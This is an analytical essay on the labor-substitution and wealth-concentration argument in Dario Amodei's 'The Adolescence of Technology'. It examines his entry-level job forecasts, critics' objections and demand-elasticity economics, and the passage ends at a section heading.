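# Labor substitution and wealth concentration in Dario Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology"

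## The essay and the forecast about entry-level jobs

*The Adolescence of Technology* is an essay of about 20,000 words on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published it on his personal website on 26 January 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei oversaw research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, until he left with six colleagues, including his sister Daniela, to start Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic sells a family of AI models called Claude, mostly to businesses. Amodei's earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), described the good that AI might do. The 2026 essay covers what could go wrong before those benefits are achieved.

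Amodei asks the reader to suppose that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world around 2027, and to consider what would worry a national security adviser. The essay devotes a section to each of his five answers. The newcomers might have hostile aims of their own. Terrorists might use them to cause mass destruction, or a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even if they only took part peacefully in the economy, they might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands. The speed of change might also destabilize societies in unpredictable ways.

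The fourth section, "Player piano," covers the economic risk. A player piano plays itself from a punched paper roll. *Player Piano* is also the title of Kurt Vonnegut's first novel (1952), set in an America where machines do nearly all the work, a small class of managers and engineers runs the machines, and most other people have a choice between the army and public make-work. Amodei does not mention Vonnegut or the novel in the section, but the novel closely fits his subject.

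Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to writing. It can do anything a person working remotely can do on a computer. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when a good employee would. It has no body, though it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." In January 2026 he thought it could be as little as one to two years away, but might also be much further off.

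"Player piano" starts from the premise of an economic boom. Amodei thinks that sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible once powerful AI is at work on science, manufacturing and finance. An economy growing at 10% doubles in about seven years, and at 20% in under four; at 2%, a more usual rate for a rich country, doubling takes 35. He has two worries about what happens to people during such a boom. One is displacement, in which workers lose jobs, or never get them, because a machine does the work. The other, which he calls economic concentration of power, is that a small group controls government policy through its wealth, while other citizens lose the leverage they have as long as the economy needs their labor. Either could happen without the other. For example, most people might keep their jobs while a few very rich people dominate politics.

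### The economic ideas behind the argument

Amodei uses farming to explain how automation normally goes. Better plows made farmers more productive at part of their work. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole parts of the job, but farmers' wages kept rising because each remaining hour of human work yielded more. Economists say such machines complement workers, meaning they make the work people still do more valuable. A machine substitutes for workers when it does the work instead, as tractors and combine harvesters eventually did. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms. The share is now in the low single digits, and those farmers' descendants moved into factory jobs and later office jobs.

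That history is why economists warn against the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy holds a fixed amount of work, so any job a machine takes is lost for good. Amodei accepts the history and agrees that the amount of work isn't fixed. He expects AI to be different because he regards it as a general labor substitute, a technology that can replace people in most kinds of work, including the new jobs that automation would normally create. His reasons are that AI is improving quickly, covers a broad range of work, is advancing from the abilities of less skilled workers to those of more skilled ones, and has weaknesses that developers can easily train away.

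Amodei's replies to skeptics also discuss diffusion and comparative advantage. Diffusion is the spread of an available technology through firms and industries, which can take decades. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because their relative strengths differ. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still benefits from hiring one, because it gives her more time for surgery. By the same reasoning, people could find work alongside a superior AI, though the principle does not guarantee that the work would pay much.

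Researchers who try to measure AI's effect on jobs often start from a task-based model, which treats each job as a set of tasks that people, machines or both can do. They can then calculate an occupation's exposure, which some studies define as the share of its tasks that AI could do and others as the share for which people already use AI. The two definitions can give very different numbers for the same occupation, and high exposure under either doesn't establish whether AI will complement the workers or replace them.

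The labor share and the capital share are the parts of national income that go to workers and to owners of assets. In the United States they are roughly 60% and 40%. A technology that substituted for labor in general would tend to move income from workers to owners, so Amodei's first worry, labor substitution, contributes to his second, wealth concentration. One remedy he names is giving by the rich, and he cites the pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to donate 80% of their wealth. Company filings describe it as 80% of their equity.

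### How the forecast's wording changed

The forecast about entry-level jobs predates the essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column (2025) reported on 28 May, from an interview with Amodei, that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and drive unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. The column mentioned technology, finance, law and consulting. This much-repeated forecast is Axios' paraphrase. Amodei's quoted words are looser, describing a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year, "and 20% of people don't have jobs." Axios called this "one very possible scenario" in Amodei's mind. A day later Amodei told CNN (2025) that "we do need to raise the alarm," and CNN's headline referred to all entry-level jobs instead of half.

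In November 2025, the CBS program *60 Minutes* aired an interview with Amodei. CBS News wrote in its account that he believes that within five years AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and make unemployment "spike," but it gave no unemployment rate. His quoted words were again milder than the summary. He said that without intervention, it was hard to imagine there would not be "some significant job impact," and he worried that the impact would be broad and faster than with earlier technology.

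Amodei made the same prediction onstage at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026), and he published the essay the following week. In it he recalls having predicted that AI "could displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs" in one to five years. The essay does not include the unemployment figure of 10–20%. He also clarifies that he had not meant AI was already displacing workers, as some people thought, and that he agreed it probably was not. In a footnote he writes more firmly that AI "will disrupt" half of these jobs over one to five years. Yet near the beginning of the essay he cautions readers about everything that follows: "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood." The footnote is hard to reconcile with this caution, and Amodei does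 not give the forecast a probability, which would help.

Amodei sounded more hopeful on 5 May 2026, at an Anthropic event for the financial industry in New York. Speaking alongside Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%, which then "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, interpreted this as a shift from saying jobs will disappear to saying they will multiply. Amodei was invoking the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century British economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that more efficient steam engines raised coal consumption because people found more uses for cheaper power. On this view, if AI makes legal advice cheap, people will buy so much more of it that lawyers stay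 busy.

The change is smaller than it looks, because the January essay contains the same arithmetic, in which people do ten times more of the 10% of the work left to them. The essay uses it to describe a middle stage of automation, which ends once machines do everything or almost everything. In the New York remarks that Lichtenberg reports, Amodei described only that stage, though he added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that a system under unusual strain can show "weird behaviors and this big disruption."

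Five weeks later, Amodei was blunter in a second essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026 according to AP's *Anthropic Pledges $200 Million to Research AI's Impact* (2026). He saw "a decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and enduring job loss despite all efforts to prevent it, and wrote that this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology." In January he had focused mostly on the short-term shock and allowed that labor markets might recover. In the June essay he treated permanent loss as a real prospect, but did not estimate what share of jobs would be lost or when.

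Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) uses similar language, describing some displacement as possibly intrinsic to the technology and adding that the company cannot say how much. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic built its policy proposals around scenarios of 5% and 10% unemployment. The 10% figure is the bottom of the range that Axios had reported a year earlier.

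Amodei's latest statement concerns the pace of deployment, which means putting finished AI systems to work, as distinct from developing stronger ones. On 7 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reported his view that employment risks could affect that pace in the United States. A Chinese financial news service, 格隆汇, put it more strongly in *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), reporting that he said deployment might need to slow down because of those risks. On development, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. 格隆汇 adds that he thinks such an agreement extremely unlikely but worth trying for. In the January essay he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology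 "fundamentally untenable," arguing that authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. His condition about China keeps that reasoning, but his openness to slower deployment for the sake of jobs goes beyond it.

### What the forecast leaves open

None of these versions is precise enough to score as it stands.

| Version | What happens to half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Unemployment | Five years end in |
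|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Axios | AI "could wipe out" the jobs | 10–20% | May 2030 |
| November 2025, CBS News | AI "could wipe out" the jobs | A "spike," no figure | November 2030 |
| January 2026, Amodei, main text | AI "could displace" the jobs; later, the jobs are "disrupted" | Not mentioned | May 2030 or January 2031 |
| January 2026, Amodei, footnote | AI "will disrupt" the jobs | Not mentioned | January 2031 |
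| June 2026, Amodei | No share given; enduring job loss is "a decent possibility" | Not mentioned | No date given |

Amodei does not say which occupations count as white-collar, or how far into a career a job stops being entry-level. His examples are junior posts in finance, consulting and law. The size of the forecast depends a good deal on whether it also covers other desk workers, such as clerks and call-center staff. It is also unclear what he would count as a lost job. An employer can halve its junior posts without layoffs, by promoting or losing the people who hold them and hiring nobody new. Most of that decline would not show up in layoff figures. The sequence Axios sketched in 2025 begins this way, with companies that stop opening jobs and then stop refilling them.

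"Disrupted" is the vaguest word in the forecast. Kahn reported the forecast as a prediction that half of the jobs "will be eliminated," and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column on the essay printed the footnote under the label "Massive job loss." Amodei uses "displace" and "disrupt" for the same forecast, so elimination is a fair reading. But he also writes of AI disrupting large companies and the global economy, where the word doesn't imply that they cease to exist. If an employer automates 90% of a junior analyst's work and keeps her on to do ten times as much of the rest, her job has been disrupted if the word means "changed," but not if it means "eliminated." The same facts could therefore make the forecast look nearly right or badly wrong, depending on the reading.

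The forecast about unemployment was a separate claim from the one about entry-level jobs. Half of those jobs could vanish while unemployment stayed well under 10%, because a graduate who fails to find a post in consulting and takes a job in a shop is employed, and one who gives up looking does not count as unemployed. When Amodei left out the unemployment figure in January, he removed the part of the forecast that was easiest to check against official statistics.

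Amodei first recalls the forecast as something he said in 2025 and later restates it in the present tense, so its range of one to five years could start in 2025 or when the essay was published. The early end of the range matters less. One year from the Axios interview passed in May 2026, but the forecast did not fail then because it allowed up to five years. It counts as a prediction only if the reader relies on the word "will" in the footnote, since a claim that something "could" happen is not disproved if it never does.

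The range also looks odd beside Amodei's expectations for the technology. He suspects that powerful AI, which he says could do most or all jobs, will arrive in much less than five years, yet the range allows more time than that for half of entry-level office jobs to disappear. He explains the gap by slow adoption. From talking to people at many kinds of companies, he believes that adoption will take years in some places, so the social effects will trail the invention. He still expects a shorter delay than others do. He argues that businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and that start-ups will either help slow companies adopt it or put them out of business.

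Amodei's jobs forecast depends on his being right about both what AI can do and how quickly businesses will use it. An earlier prediction of his was close on what AI could do but well off on how quickly other companies would adopt it. Early in 2025, as Kahn recalls, Amodei said that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. That turned out to be largely true inside Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was still about 20–40% in January 2026, up from almost nothing three years before.

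### Objections and the charge of self-interest

Some of the objections are economic. Critics accused Amodei of the lump-of-labor fallacy, and he tells the farming story in the essay partly to show that he knows how labor markets usually recover. Others doubt that AI will take over entire jobs. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster that carried CNN's report on the May 2025 interview, cited experts who expect AI to automate certain tasks within jobs. On stage in New York, Dimon said that capitalist society "is very good at recreating jobs," but granted that a town that loses its factory may not be better off.

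Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has said the public should listen to economists rather than Amodei about how technology affects employment. He has a point, since knowing how AI models improve doesn't teach someone how labor markets adjust. But economists disagree with one another. Amodei writes that many of them agreed with his warning, and he thanks one, Erik Brynjolfsson, for comments on drafts of the essay. Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*). Edwards, an economist who spoke to the newsletter Platformer, objects to the way such forecasts dismiss American workers. She also thinks the country is woefully unprepared for mass unemployment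 and should start planning for it, which is close to what Amodei wants.

The other complaint is that the warning serves as marketing. Predicting that AI will soon do the work of half of all junior office staff also promotes AI to employers. CBS News reported that businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in late 2025, and that some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of overhyping the risks to boost the company's reputation and sales. Axios noted the irony that he gave his May 2025 warning after a day onstage promoting his own products' ability to write code. Kahn calls the essay in part "a novella-length marketing message," because the safety measures that Amodei recommends also make Claude more reliable and so easier to sell, but he adds that this does not make Amodei insincere.

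Amodei has responded several times to the charge that AI companies' warnings are hype. In May 2025 he said skeptics should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" He told CBS that some of his claims could already be verified, that others would depend on the future, and that "we're calling it as best we can." In the June 2026 essay he wrote that he warns about jobs to give governments and companies the best chance to adapt, and that he is not trying to be a "prophet of doom."

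By then Amodei also faced a complaint from within the AI industry, where people had begun to say that public hostility showed a need for "better marketing." He rejected this, arguing that people worry because the risks are real. The industry complaint is compatible with the earlier one, since a forecast that helps sell AI to employers can also frighten their employees.

Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) extends the suspicion to regulation, arguing that Amodei asks for rules that Anthropic can afford. The January essay gives a partial answer: the transparency laws that Anthropic supported in California and New York exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Those laws concern safety, though, and have little to do with jobs. On jobs, Amodei's best evidence against the charge is that he has asked for taxes on his own industry. In 2025 he suggested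 to Axios that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of an AI model could go to the government for redistribution, and said that this was obviously not in his economic interest.

Amodei's softer tone in May 2026 again raised questions about his motives. Lichtenberg suggested that either new evidence had changed Amodei's mind or talk of a bloodbath had become too damaging for a company in a lawsuit with the Pentagon. Neither explanation fits the June essay very well, because Amodei wrote there, just five weeks later, that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to AI.

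The forecast, sincere or not, can affect what it predicts. If an employer believes Amodei and cuts junior hiring, the cuts add to the job losses he predicted, whether or not any AI model can do the work. Two days after the first interview, Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) reported that chief executives were acting on what AI leaders told them. Some companies were already backtracking. Axios warned that if the technology falls short, these executives will have caused a needless upheaval that harmed their employees.

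## The argument that AI replaces human labor in general

Amodei begins his argument with farming, where machines took over nearly all the work and people found other jobs. He then gives four reasons to think AI will be different, and writes that he would "bet pretty strongly against" a repeat.

### Farm machinery in three stages

Amodei describes three stages. Machines first help with parts of the job, then take over whole tasks, and finally do almost everything, as combine harvesters did, so people leave for other industries. In the second stage, he argues, when machines do 90% of the work, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, so the same labor yields ten times the output. Citing the Jevons paradox, he suggests that even the number of farmers may have grown during this stage.

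The arithmetic of the second stage omits demand. Ten times the output keeps everyone employed only if customers buy it. In New York, according to Lichtenberg, Amodei was recalling arguments by Alex Imas, a University of Chicago economist. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* describes a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make ten, and customers still want about ten calculators in total, the firm fires nine workers, but if the lower price attracts enough new buyers, it hires more.

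The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which the quantity customers buy rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose output per worker rises tenfold, the price falls to a tenth, and *e* is the same at every price. Customers then buy 10^*e* times as much. Since each worker makes ten times as much, the industry needs 10^*e* ÷ 10, or 10^(*e*−1), times as many workers.

| Elasticity *e* | Quantity sold after a tenfold gain | Workers needed for every 100 before, tenfold gain | Workers needed for every 100 before, hundredfold gain |
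|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 1.5 times | 15 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 316 | 1,000 |

The blog Continuations makes the same calculation for the break-even case and concludes that demand for many products clearly won't rise tenfold. It adds that prices fall in step with costs only in competitive markets, because a monopolist can keep much of the saving as profit. A smaller price cut means fewer sales, and so fewer jobs than the table shows. But if incomes doubled every four to seven years, as they would in Amodei's boom, people would buy more of many things at any given price, provided the income reached them.

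Amodei's statement that people can simply do ten times more of the remaining work therefore describes one case, *e* = 1, in which total spending on the product stays the same. Employment grows, as in the Jevons paradox, only if the elasticity is above 1. The fact that a machine does 90% of a job doesn't determine which case applies, and Amodei offers no evidence about demand. This omission makes his account of the second stage too optimistic, because where demand responds weakly, most of the jobs could disappear while people still did an essential tenth of the work. The problem affects his hopeful remarks in New York more than the January essay, whose pessimism concerns the third stage.

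The elasticity of demand for office work is mostly a guess. Fortune (2026) asks whether cheaper legal memos, financial models and consulting decks would meet a large unmet demand, or whether AI would do the same work with fewer people. Elasticity can also change over time. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) found in two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries that automation at first created jobs because demand was highly elastic. Once customers had about as much as they wanted, further gains in productivity reduced employment. The growth phase lasted a century or more in manufacturing, but other products may never have one.

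### How well farming fits the account

Amodei's modern figures are consistent with those of Farm Bureau, the American farmers' organization, which counts about 2.5 million direct farm jobs, less than 2% of the national workforce. Lebergott (1966), in *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960*, estimated that farming occupied nearly 75% of the American labor force in 1800, the first year of his series. Amodei's 90% is the share of people living on farms 250 years ago, so it cannot be compared directly with Lebergott's estimate or read as a share of jobs. For Europe, Amodei gives 50–60% of employment. Campop (2024), a population-history group at Cambridge, puts agriculture at 47% of the labor force in England and Wales in 1701, but England industrialized early, so the European average could still have been in his range.

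Amodei is more cautious than he needs to be about the number of farmers. Lebergott counts 1.4 million American farm workers in 1800 and a peak of 11.8 million in 1910, but the Jevons paradox probably explains little of the increase. Lebergott attributes the growth of 1840–60 mainly to a huge increase in population, and that of 1860–80 to American success in export markets. Farmland also expanded, more than tripling in area between 1850 and 1910, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Farms and Farm Structure*. The machines themselves reduced the need for workers. The reaper replaced much of the seasonal labor at harvest, and the thresher let farmers stop keeping a hired man through the winter.

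Food is a poor candidate for the paradox because people can eat only so much. *Modelling the health impact of food taxes and subsidies with price elasticities* cites a New Zealand estimate of about 0.17 for the price elasticity of demand for all food, with a wide margin of error. *Changes in the nutrient content of American diets* gives about 0.45 for meat, poultry, fruit and starchy foods in the United States. With a fixed population and no exports, these elasticities imply that a tenfold gain in productivity would leave work for between 15 and 28 of every 100 farm workers. Demand was probably more responsive in the 19th century, when many families spent up to half of their income on basic food, but the elasticity would have had to be far higher to exceed 1.

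Exports are also a weak precedent for a technology that is on sale nearly everywhere at once, because one country can expand by winning customers from others, but the world as a whole can't. Between 1860 and 1880, American farm employment grew from 5.9 million to 8.9 million, while Britain's fell by about 15%.

The third stage took a long time. Manufacturers first sold combines in the 1880s, but Olmstead and Rhode count only 4,000 on American farms in 1920 and 190,000 in 1940. By 1950 the machines harvested almost 95% of the wheat acreage. Farm employment halved between 1910 and 1960, partly because farmers' children took other work. Leaving farm work also depended on other jobs being available. Between 1931 and 1933, during the worst of the Depression, about 750,000 more people moved to farms than left them.

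Optimists about AI use the same history. The venture capital firm a16z, in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, points out that farming fell from about a third of American jobs in the early 20th century to about 2% in 2017, while its workers moved into industries that nobody had imagined. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* gives the example of colonial farm laborers, who would have wrongly expected poverty if a time traveler had described the combine to them. Amodei accepts all of this but differs from the optimists over whether the next unimagined industries will need people.

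### Speed and breadth

Amodei's first reason for doubt is speed. He writes that in two years, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or almost all of the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. He acknowledges in a footnote that engineers do much else, such as testing software and managing the computers it runs on. He says the speed implies an unusually painful transition but doesn't settle whether employment eventually recovers.

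A change that takes 70 years, as the combine did, gives one generation time to retire and the next time to choose another trade, while a change that takes five can reach a student's chosen field before they finish their degree. Lichtenberg adds that the Jevons paradox also takes time, because customers have to find new uses for the cheaper service and employers have to decide to expand.

If AI kept accelerating, as Amodei thinks it may, workers could retrain for one job after another and lose each of them. Short transitions with no recovery in between would look much like permanent job loss. But this would happen only if AI kept replacing workers in their new jobs, and rapid progress alone doesn't show that it would.

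Amodei's second reason, cognitive breadth, is meant to supply that step. He makes two claims about it, and the milder one is that AI will disrupt similar occupations at the same time. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so a graduate who can't find work in one could normally try the others. If AI disrupts all three, she has to look for less similar work. By itself, this makes the transition harder, much as speed does.

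Amodei's stronger claim is that AI will also be good at the jobs that would normally replace the lost ones, because it increasingly matches the general range of human mental abilities. Farmers, by contrast, could move to factories because a threshing machine can't run a loom. The idea of AI as a general labor substitute depends on Amodei's claim. Without it, his other reasons would only support predicting a bad or unequal decade, after which workers could move into new kinds of jobs, as farmers did.

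*The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans, uses a framework by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which automation displaces labor when machines take over tasks, and innovation reinstates labor when it creates new tasks at which people have the advantage. In these terms, Amodei predicts that reinstatement will fail. This is nearly true by definition for powerful AI, since a system that can do anything a remote worker can do could also do any remote job invented later. Comparative advantage might still leave people some work, though Amodei expects it to pay very little.

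For AI that falls short of the definition, the claim is a forecast about how evenly AI will improve. If AI stayed much weaker at some mental tasks than at others, new jobs could form around those weaknesses. Amodei grants in a footnote that AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from people's, but thinks this may not matter because the models are improving fairly evenly in every respect.

The history of coal offers a parallel that supports Amodei's argument. *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox*, by Newport, recounts that Jevons set out his paradox in *The Coal Question* (1865). He was right that efficient engines would increase the use of coal, but Continuations notes that his forecasts of total demand failed because he did not allow for oil and gas. Greater efficiency can raise demand for a resource as long as nothing else does its job better. Human labor has never had a general substitute,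 but if Amodei is right, AI will soon become one.

Some readers think Amodei understates the point. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the basic explanation "solid" and the case conservative. He wonders why AI this capable would only disrupt employment.

### The ability ladder and the "underclass"

Amodei's third reason is that, across a wide range of tasks, AI seems to be advancing from the bottom of the ability ladder to the top. Anthropic's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong at coding, and he sees the same progression starting in office work generally. When a machine replaces one skill, a worker can learn another. But retraining helps much less if AI replaces everyone below a certain level of intellectual ability, because ability is hard to change. He fears that such people could become an unemployed or very poorly paid "underclass."

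Taken alone, the ladder would show that the losses fall unequally, not that the total amount of human work shrinks. The argument also conflates how well a model does a task with how intelligent a person is. Even a mediocre coder has some of a demanding skill, and may well be more intelligent than most people. Junior staff in law and consulting are mostly graduates who lack experience, which they would gain with time if someone employed them. Many people who did badly at school do physical or personal work that an AI model can't do without a body. So most of the people who would lose work first under the forecast about entry-level jobs are not the people Amodei has in mind when he writes of an underclass.

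What happens to less skilled workers also depends on which tasks AI takes. Autor and Thompson (2026) explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* that when machines remove the simpler tasks in an occupation, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do earn more. When machines remove the hardest tasks, more people can do the job and wages tend to fall. If AI takes over simple tasks first, this supports Amodei's worry about the people who depend on them. As AI moves on to harder tasks, the effect could reverse within some occupations. *The task is not the job*, a post on the economics blog Silicon Continent, gives the example of a nurse practitioner who uses AI to diagnose patients who once had to see a doctor, which would help nurses at the expense of doctors. However, Autor and Thompson are writing about specialized knowledge and training, which people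 can acquire, while Amodei means a more or less fixed trait and gives no evidence that job losses will follow it.

Amodei offers a precedent in skill-biased technological change, the theory that computers and the internet raised demand for skilled workers relative to the less skilled. He expects AI's bias to be more extreme, and he is not reassured by the precedent because many economists believe it widened the wage gap, though he notes that others dispute this. The comparison fits only part of the rise in AI's abilities that he describes. Computers continued to complement skilled workers, whereas an AI that kept improving would favor them for a while and then replace them too, at which point owning assets would matter more than being clever.

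### Gaps that AI companies can close

The fourth reason is that AI's weaknesses don't last. New machines usually leave gaps for people to fill. Amodei imagines a machine that makes widgets but needs someone to load the raw material. Even if loading takes only 1% of the effort of making widgets by hand, he says, workers can make 100 times as many. As in the farming example, he doesn't account for whether customers would buy that many. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, a hundredfold productivity gain leaves 10 of every 100 jobs.

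Amodei's main point is that AI companies look for the gaps after each release, collect examples of the tasks that a model fails at, and train the next model on them. Early image models drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, a flaw that developers soon fixed although many people had thought it was permanent. If all gaps close like this, the second stage, in which people earn more by doing what machines can't, will be short.

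Automation could raise a worker's pay until shortly before it eliminates the job. Gans points out that when machines take over minor tasks, people can give more attention to the ones that decide quality, such as a lawyer's strategy, which can make those workers more valuable. Amodei said something similar in New York when he cited Amdahl's law, the computer science principle that a system's slowest part limits its speed. But employers also have the most reason to automate the last human task. In an example from Imas, automating a task costs $10 million, and the firm saves the worker's whole salary only if none of the job's 19 other tasks still need a person.

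Some gaps come from responsibility more than ability. Silicon Continent argues that employers buy bundles of tasks, and that many bundles include responsibility for the result. An accountant signs an audit that banks and regulators rely on, and can be held liable if it is wrong. A manager decides who gets the budget, and others accept the decision partly because the company can fire her if it goes badly. Nobody can sue an AI model, however well it is trained. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94% probability that the work of accountants and auditors would be automated. The United States still has 1.6 million of them, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that their number will grow 5% by 2034, while the number of bookkeeping clerks, who mostly record transactions, will fall 6%.

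This is the best objection to Amodei's fourth reason, because it identifies work that AI companies can't take over by improving their models. Silicon Continent concedes that governments could in principle give AI some legal standing, but the courts, registries and licensing systems behind human accountability took centuries to develop. The objection is weaker as a defense of the number of jobs, because one person can sign for a great deal of work done by AI. In Silicon Continent's own example of travel agents, employment is more than 60% below its dot-com peak, while average weekly earnings in travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025 as the remaining agents moved to wealthier clients and more complicated trips.

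### Slow adoption and lean start-ups

Some skeptics accept that AI could do most work but expect it to diffuse slowly. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts Amodei among "the alarmed," who expect AI to substitute for much of white-collar labor over roughly a decade. Tawil contrasts them with "the patient," such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect gradual change over several decades or more. Amodei argues that slow diffusion will "merely buy us time," and probably less than people think.

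The time gained from slow adoption matters more than Amodei's "merely" suggests. If adoption took 40 years, most of today's workers could retire before it finished, and their children could plan around it, as farmers' children did. Speed, the first of his four reasons, would no longer support his argument, but breadth still would, since AI could spread slowly and still be a general substitute for human labor. His reply therefore works against the view that slow diffusion makes people permanently safe, but it doesn't support the forecast of one to five years. That forecast depends on how fast companies adopt AI, which has to be measured from records of its use.

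Amodei thinks start-ups may put companies that are slow to adopt AI out of business. Companies with very few employees would then replace companies with many. The resulting job losses would be hard to predict from studies of which jobs are exposed to AI, because when an insurer goes out of business, its cleaners and receptionists lose their jobs along with its claims staff, whether or not AI can do any of their work.

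How often this would happen depends on how easily newcomers can enter the market. A small software company can start competing with a large one fairly quickly, but a new bank or hospital needs licenses and a reputation, which AI doesn't supply. Protected industries might change more slowly than Amodei expects, with incumbents keeping their customers and much of their staff.

This leads Amodei to what he calls "geographic inequality." A growing share of the world's wealth could collect in Silicon Valley, which would become its own economy, running at a different speed and leaving other places behind. A company with 50,000 employees pays wages in every town where it has an office, and those employees spend the money locally. If a start-up with 50 employees wins the same customers, much of that income goes to founders and investors instead, and stays where they live. Customers elsewhere would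 gain from lower prices, which would offset some of the loss. Amodei gives this possible consequence of his view of start-ups two sentences and no figures, so its size is unknown.

### Physical work and the human touch

Another objection is that people will move to physical work, which AI can't do from a data center. Amodei answers that machines already do much of this work in factories and will soon drive vehicles, and that powerful AI would speed up the design of robots and then control them. He expects physical work to delay the replacement of human labor, but not for long.

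Imas gives Amodei some support, arguing that employers gain most from automating jobs that consist of a few core tasks. Long-haul trucking, for example, is mostly driving. About three million Americans drive trucks for a living, and companies such as Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run autonomous trucks on some routes. Warehouse jobs that involve only picking, packing or sorting are vulnerable for the same reason. By this standard, a management consultant with seven or eight distinct tasks may be safer than a trucker, even though AI can help with more of the consultant's work. This fits poorly with Amodei's forecast, which starts with consulting.

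The same standard suggests that other physical jobs would last longer. A plumber works in a different building every day and has to diagnose problems, work skillfully by hand and talk to customers. AI could speed up the mental work of designing a robot for such jobs, but building the robots in large numbers would still take factories and materials. Amodei acknowledges in his definition of powerful AI that the physical world may slow it down. Even so, physical work would offer limited protection, because if millions of office workers competed for the jobs that robots couldn't do, wages in those jobs would tend to fall.

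Amodei adds that a disruption confined to mental work would still be "unprecedentedly large and rapid." The claim about speed is safer than the claim about size, because past automation has also been very large, as in farming, which once occupied nearly three quarters of the American labor force.

Amodei is less sure about the argument that some work needs a human touch, or is much better with one. He notes that companies already use AI widely for customer service, and that many people find it more patient than a therapist. When his sister had medical problems during a pregnancy, she found that Claude had a better bedside manner than her care providers and was better at diagnosing the problem. He accepts that a human touch matters for some tasks, but doubts there are enough such tasks to employ nearly everyone.

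His examples are weak evidence, and one of them is an anecdote about his own company's product. Customer service is also less settled than he implies. Silicon Continent describes a leading customer service company in Hangzhou, China, that had used a specialized AI model for two years and still found human agents indispensable. The agents noticed what customers left unsaid and prevented the kind of exchange that ends up on social media. A manager said that passing each call back and forth between AI and a person would have cost too much, so the agents also handled the routine parts of the conversation.

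More importantly, Amodei answers only one version of the objection. He shows that AI can be patient and attentive, which matters if customers want good service and don't mind who provides it. But Imas argues, in Silicon Continent's summary, that customers sometimes pay for something because a person made or did it. In experiments, Imas and Kristóf Madarász found that people pay extra for something others can't have, and Imas and Graelin Mandel found that this premium falls by half when a machine made it. If AI makes most goods cheap, people will have more to spend on teaching, care, hospitality, crafts and live performance, where they may want a person however good the machine is.

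That could sustain a lot of work, and better models would not necessarily erode it, but it may not sustain work for nearly everyone. In the experiments, half of the premium survived when a machine made the product, so the preference for people has limits. Silicon Continent itself asks what work there would be for the hundreds of millions who are neither artisans nor caregivers, and expects many of them to find jobs inside companies, handling conflicts and taking responsibility. Demand for human service also depends on people having money to spend. If most income went to the owners of AI companies, the number of working tutors, nurses and musicians would depend heavily on what those owners chose to buy, or on how much of their income governments redistributed.

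## What economic theory says about wages and jobs

People could still have paid work even if a machine could do any job. Whether they do, and how much they earn, depends on what the machine costs to run, what else it could be doing and which resources are scarce. Economists have published several models of this since 2024. They disagree more about which assumptions are realistic than about the logic.

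### How automation can raise or lower pay

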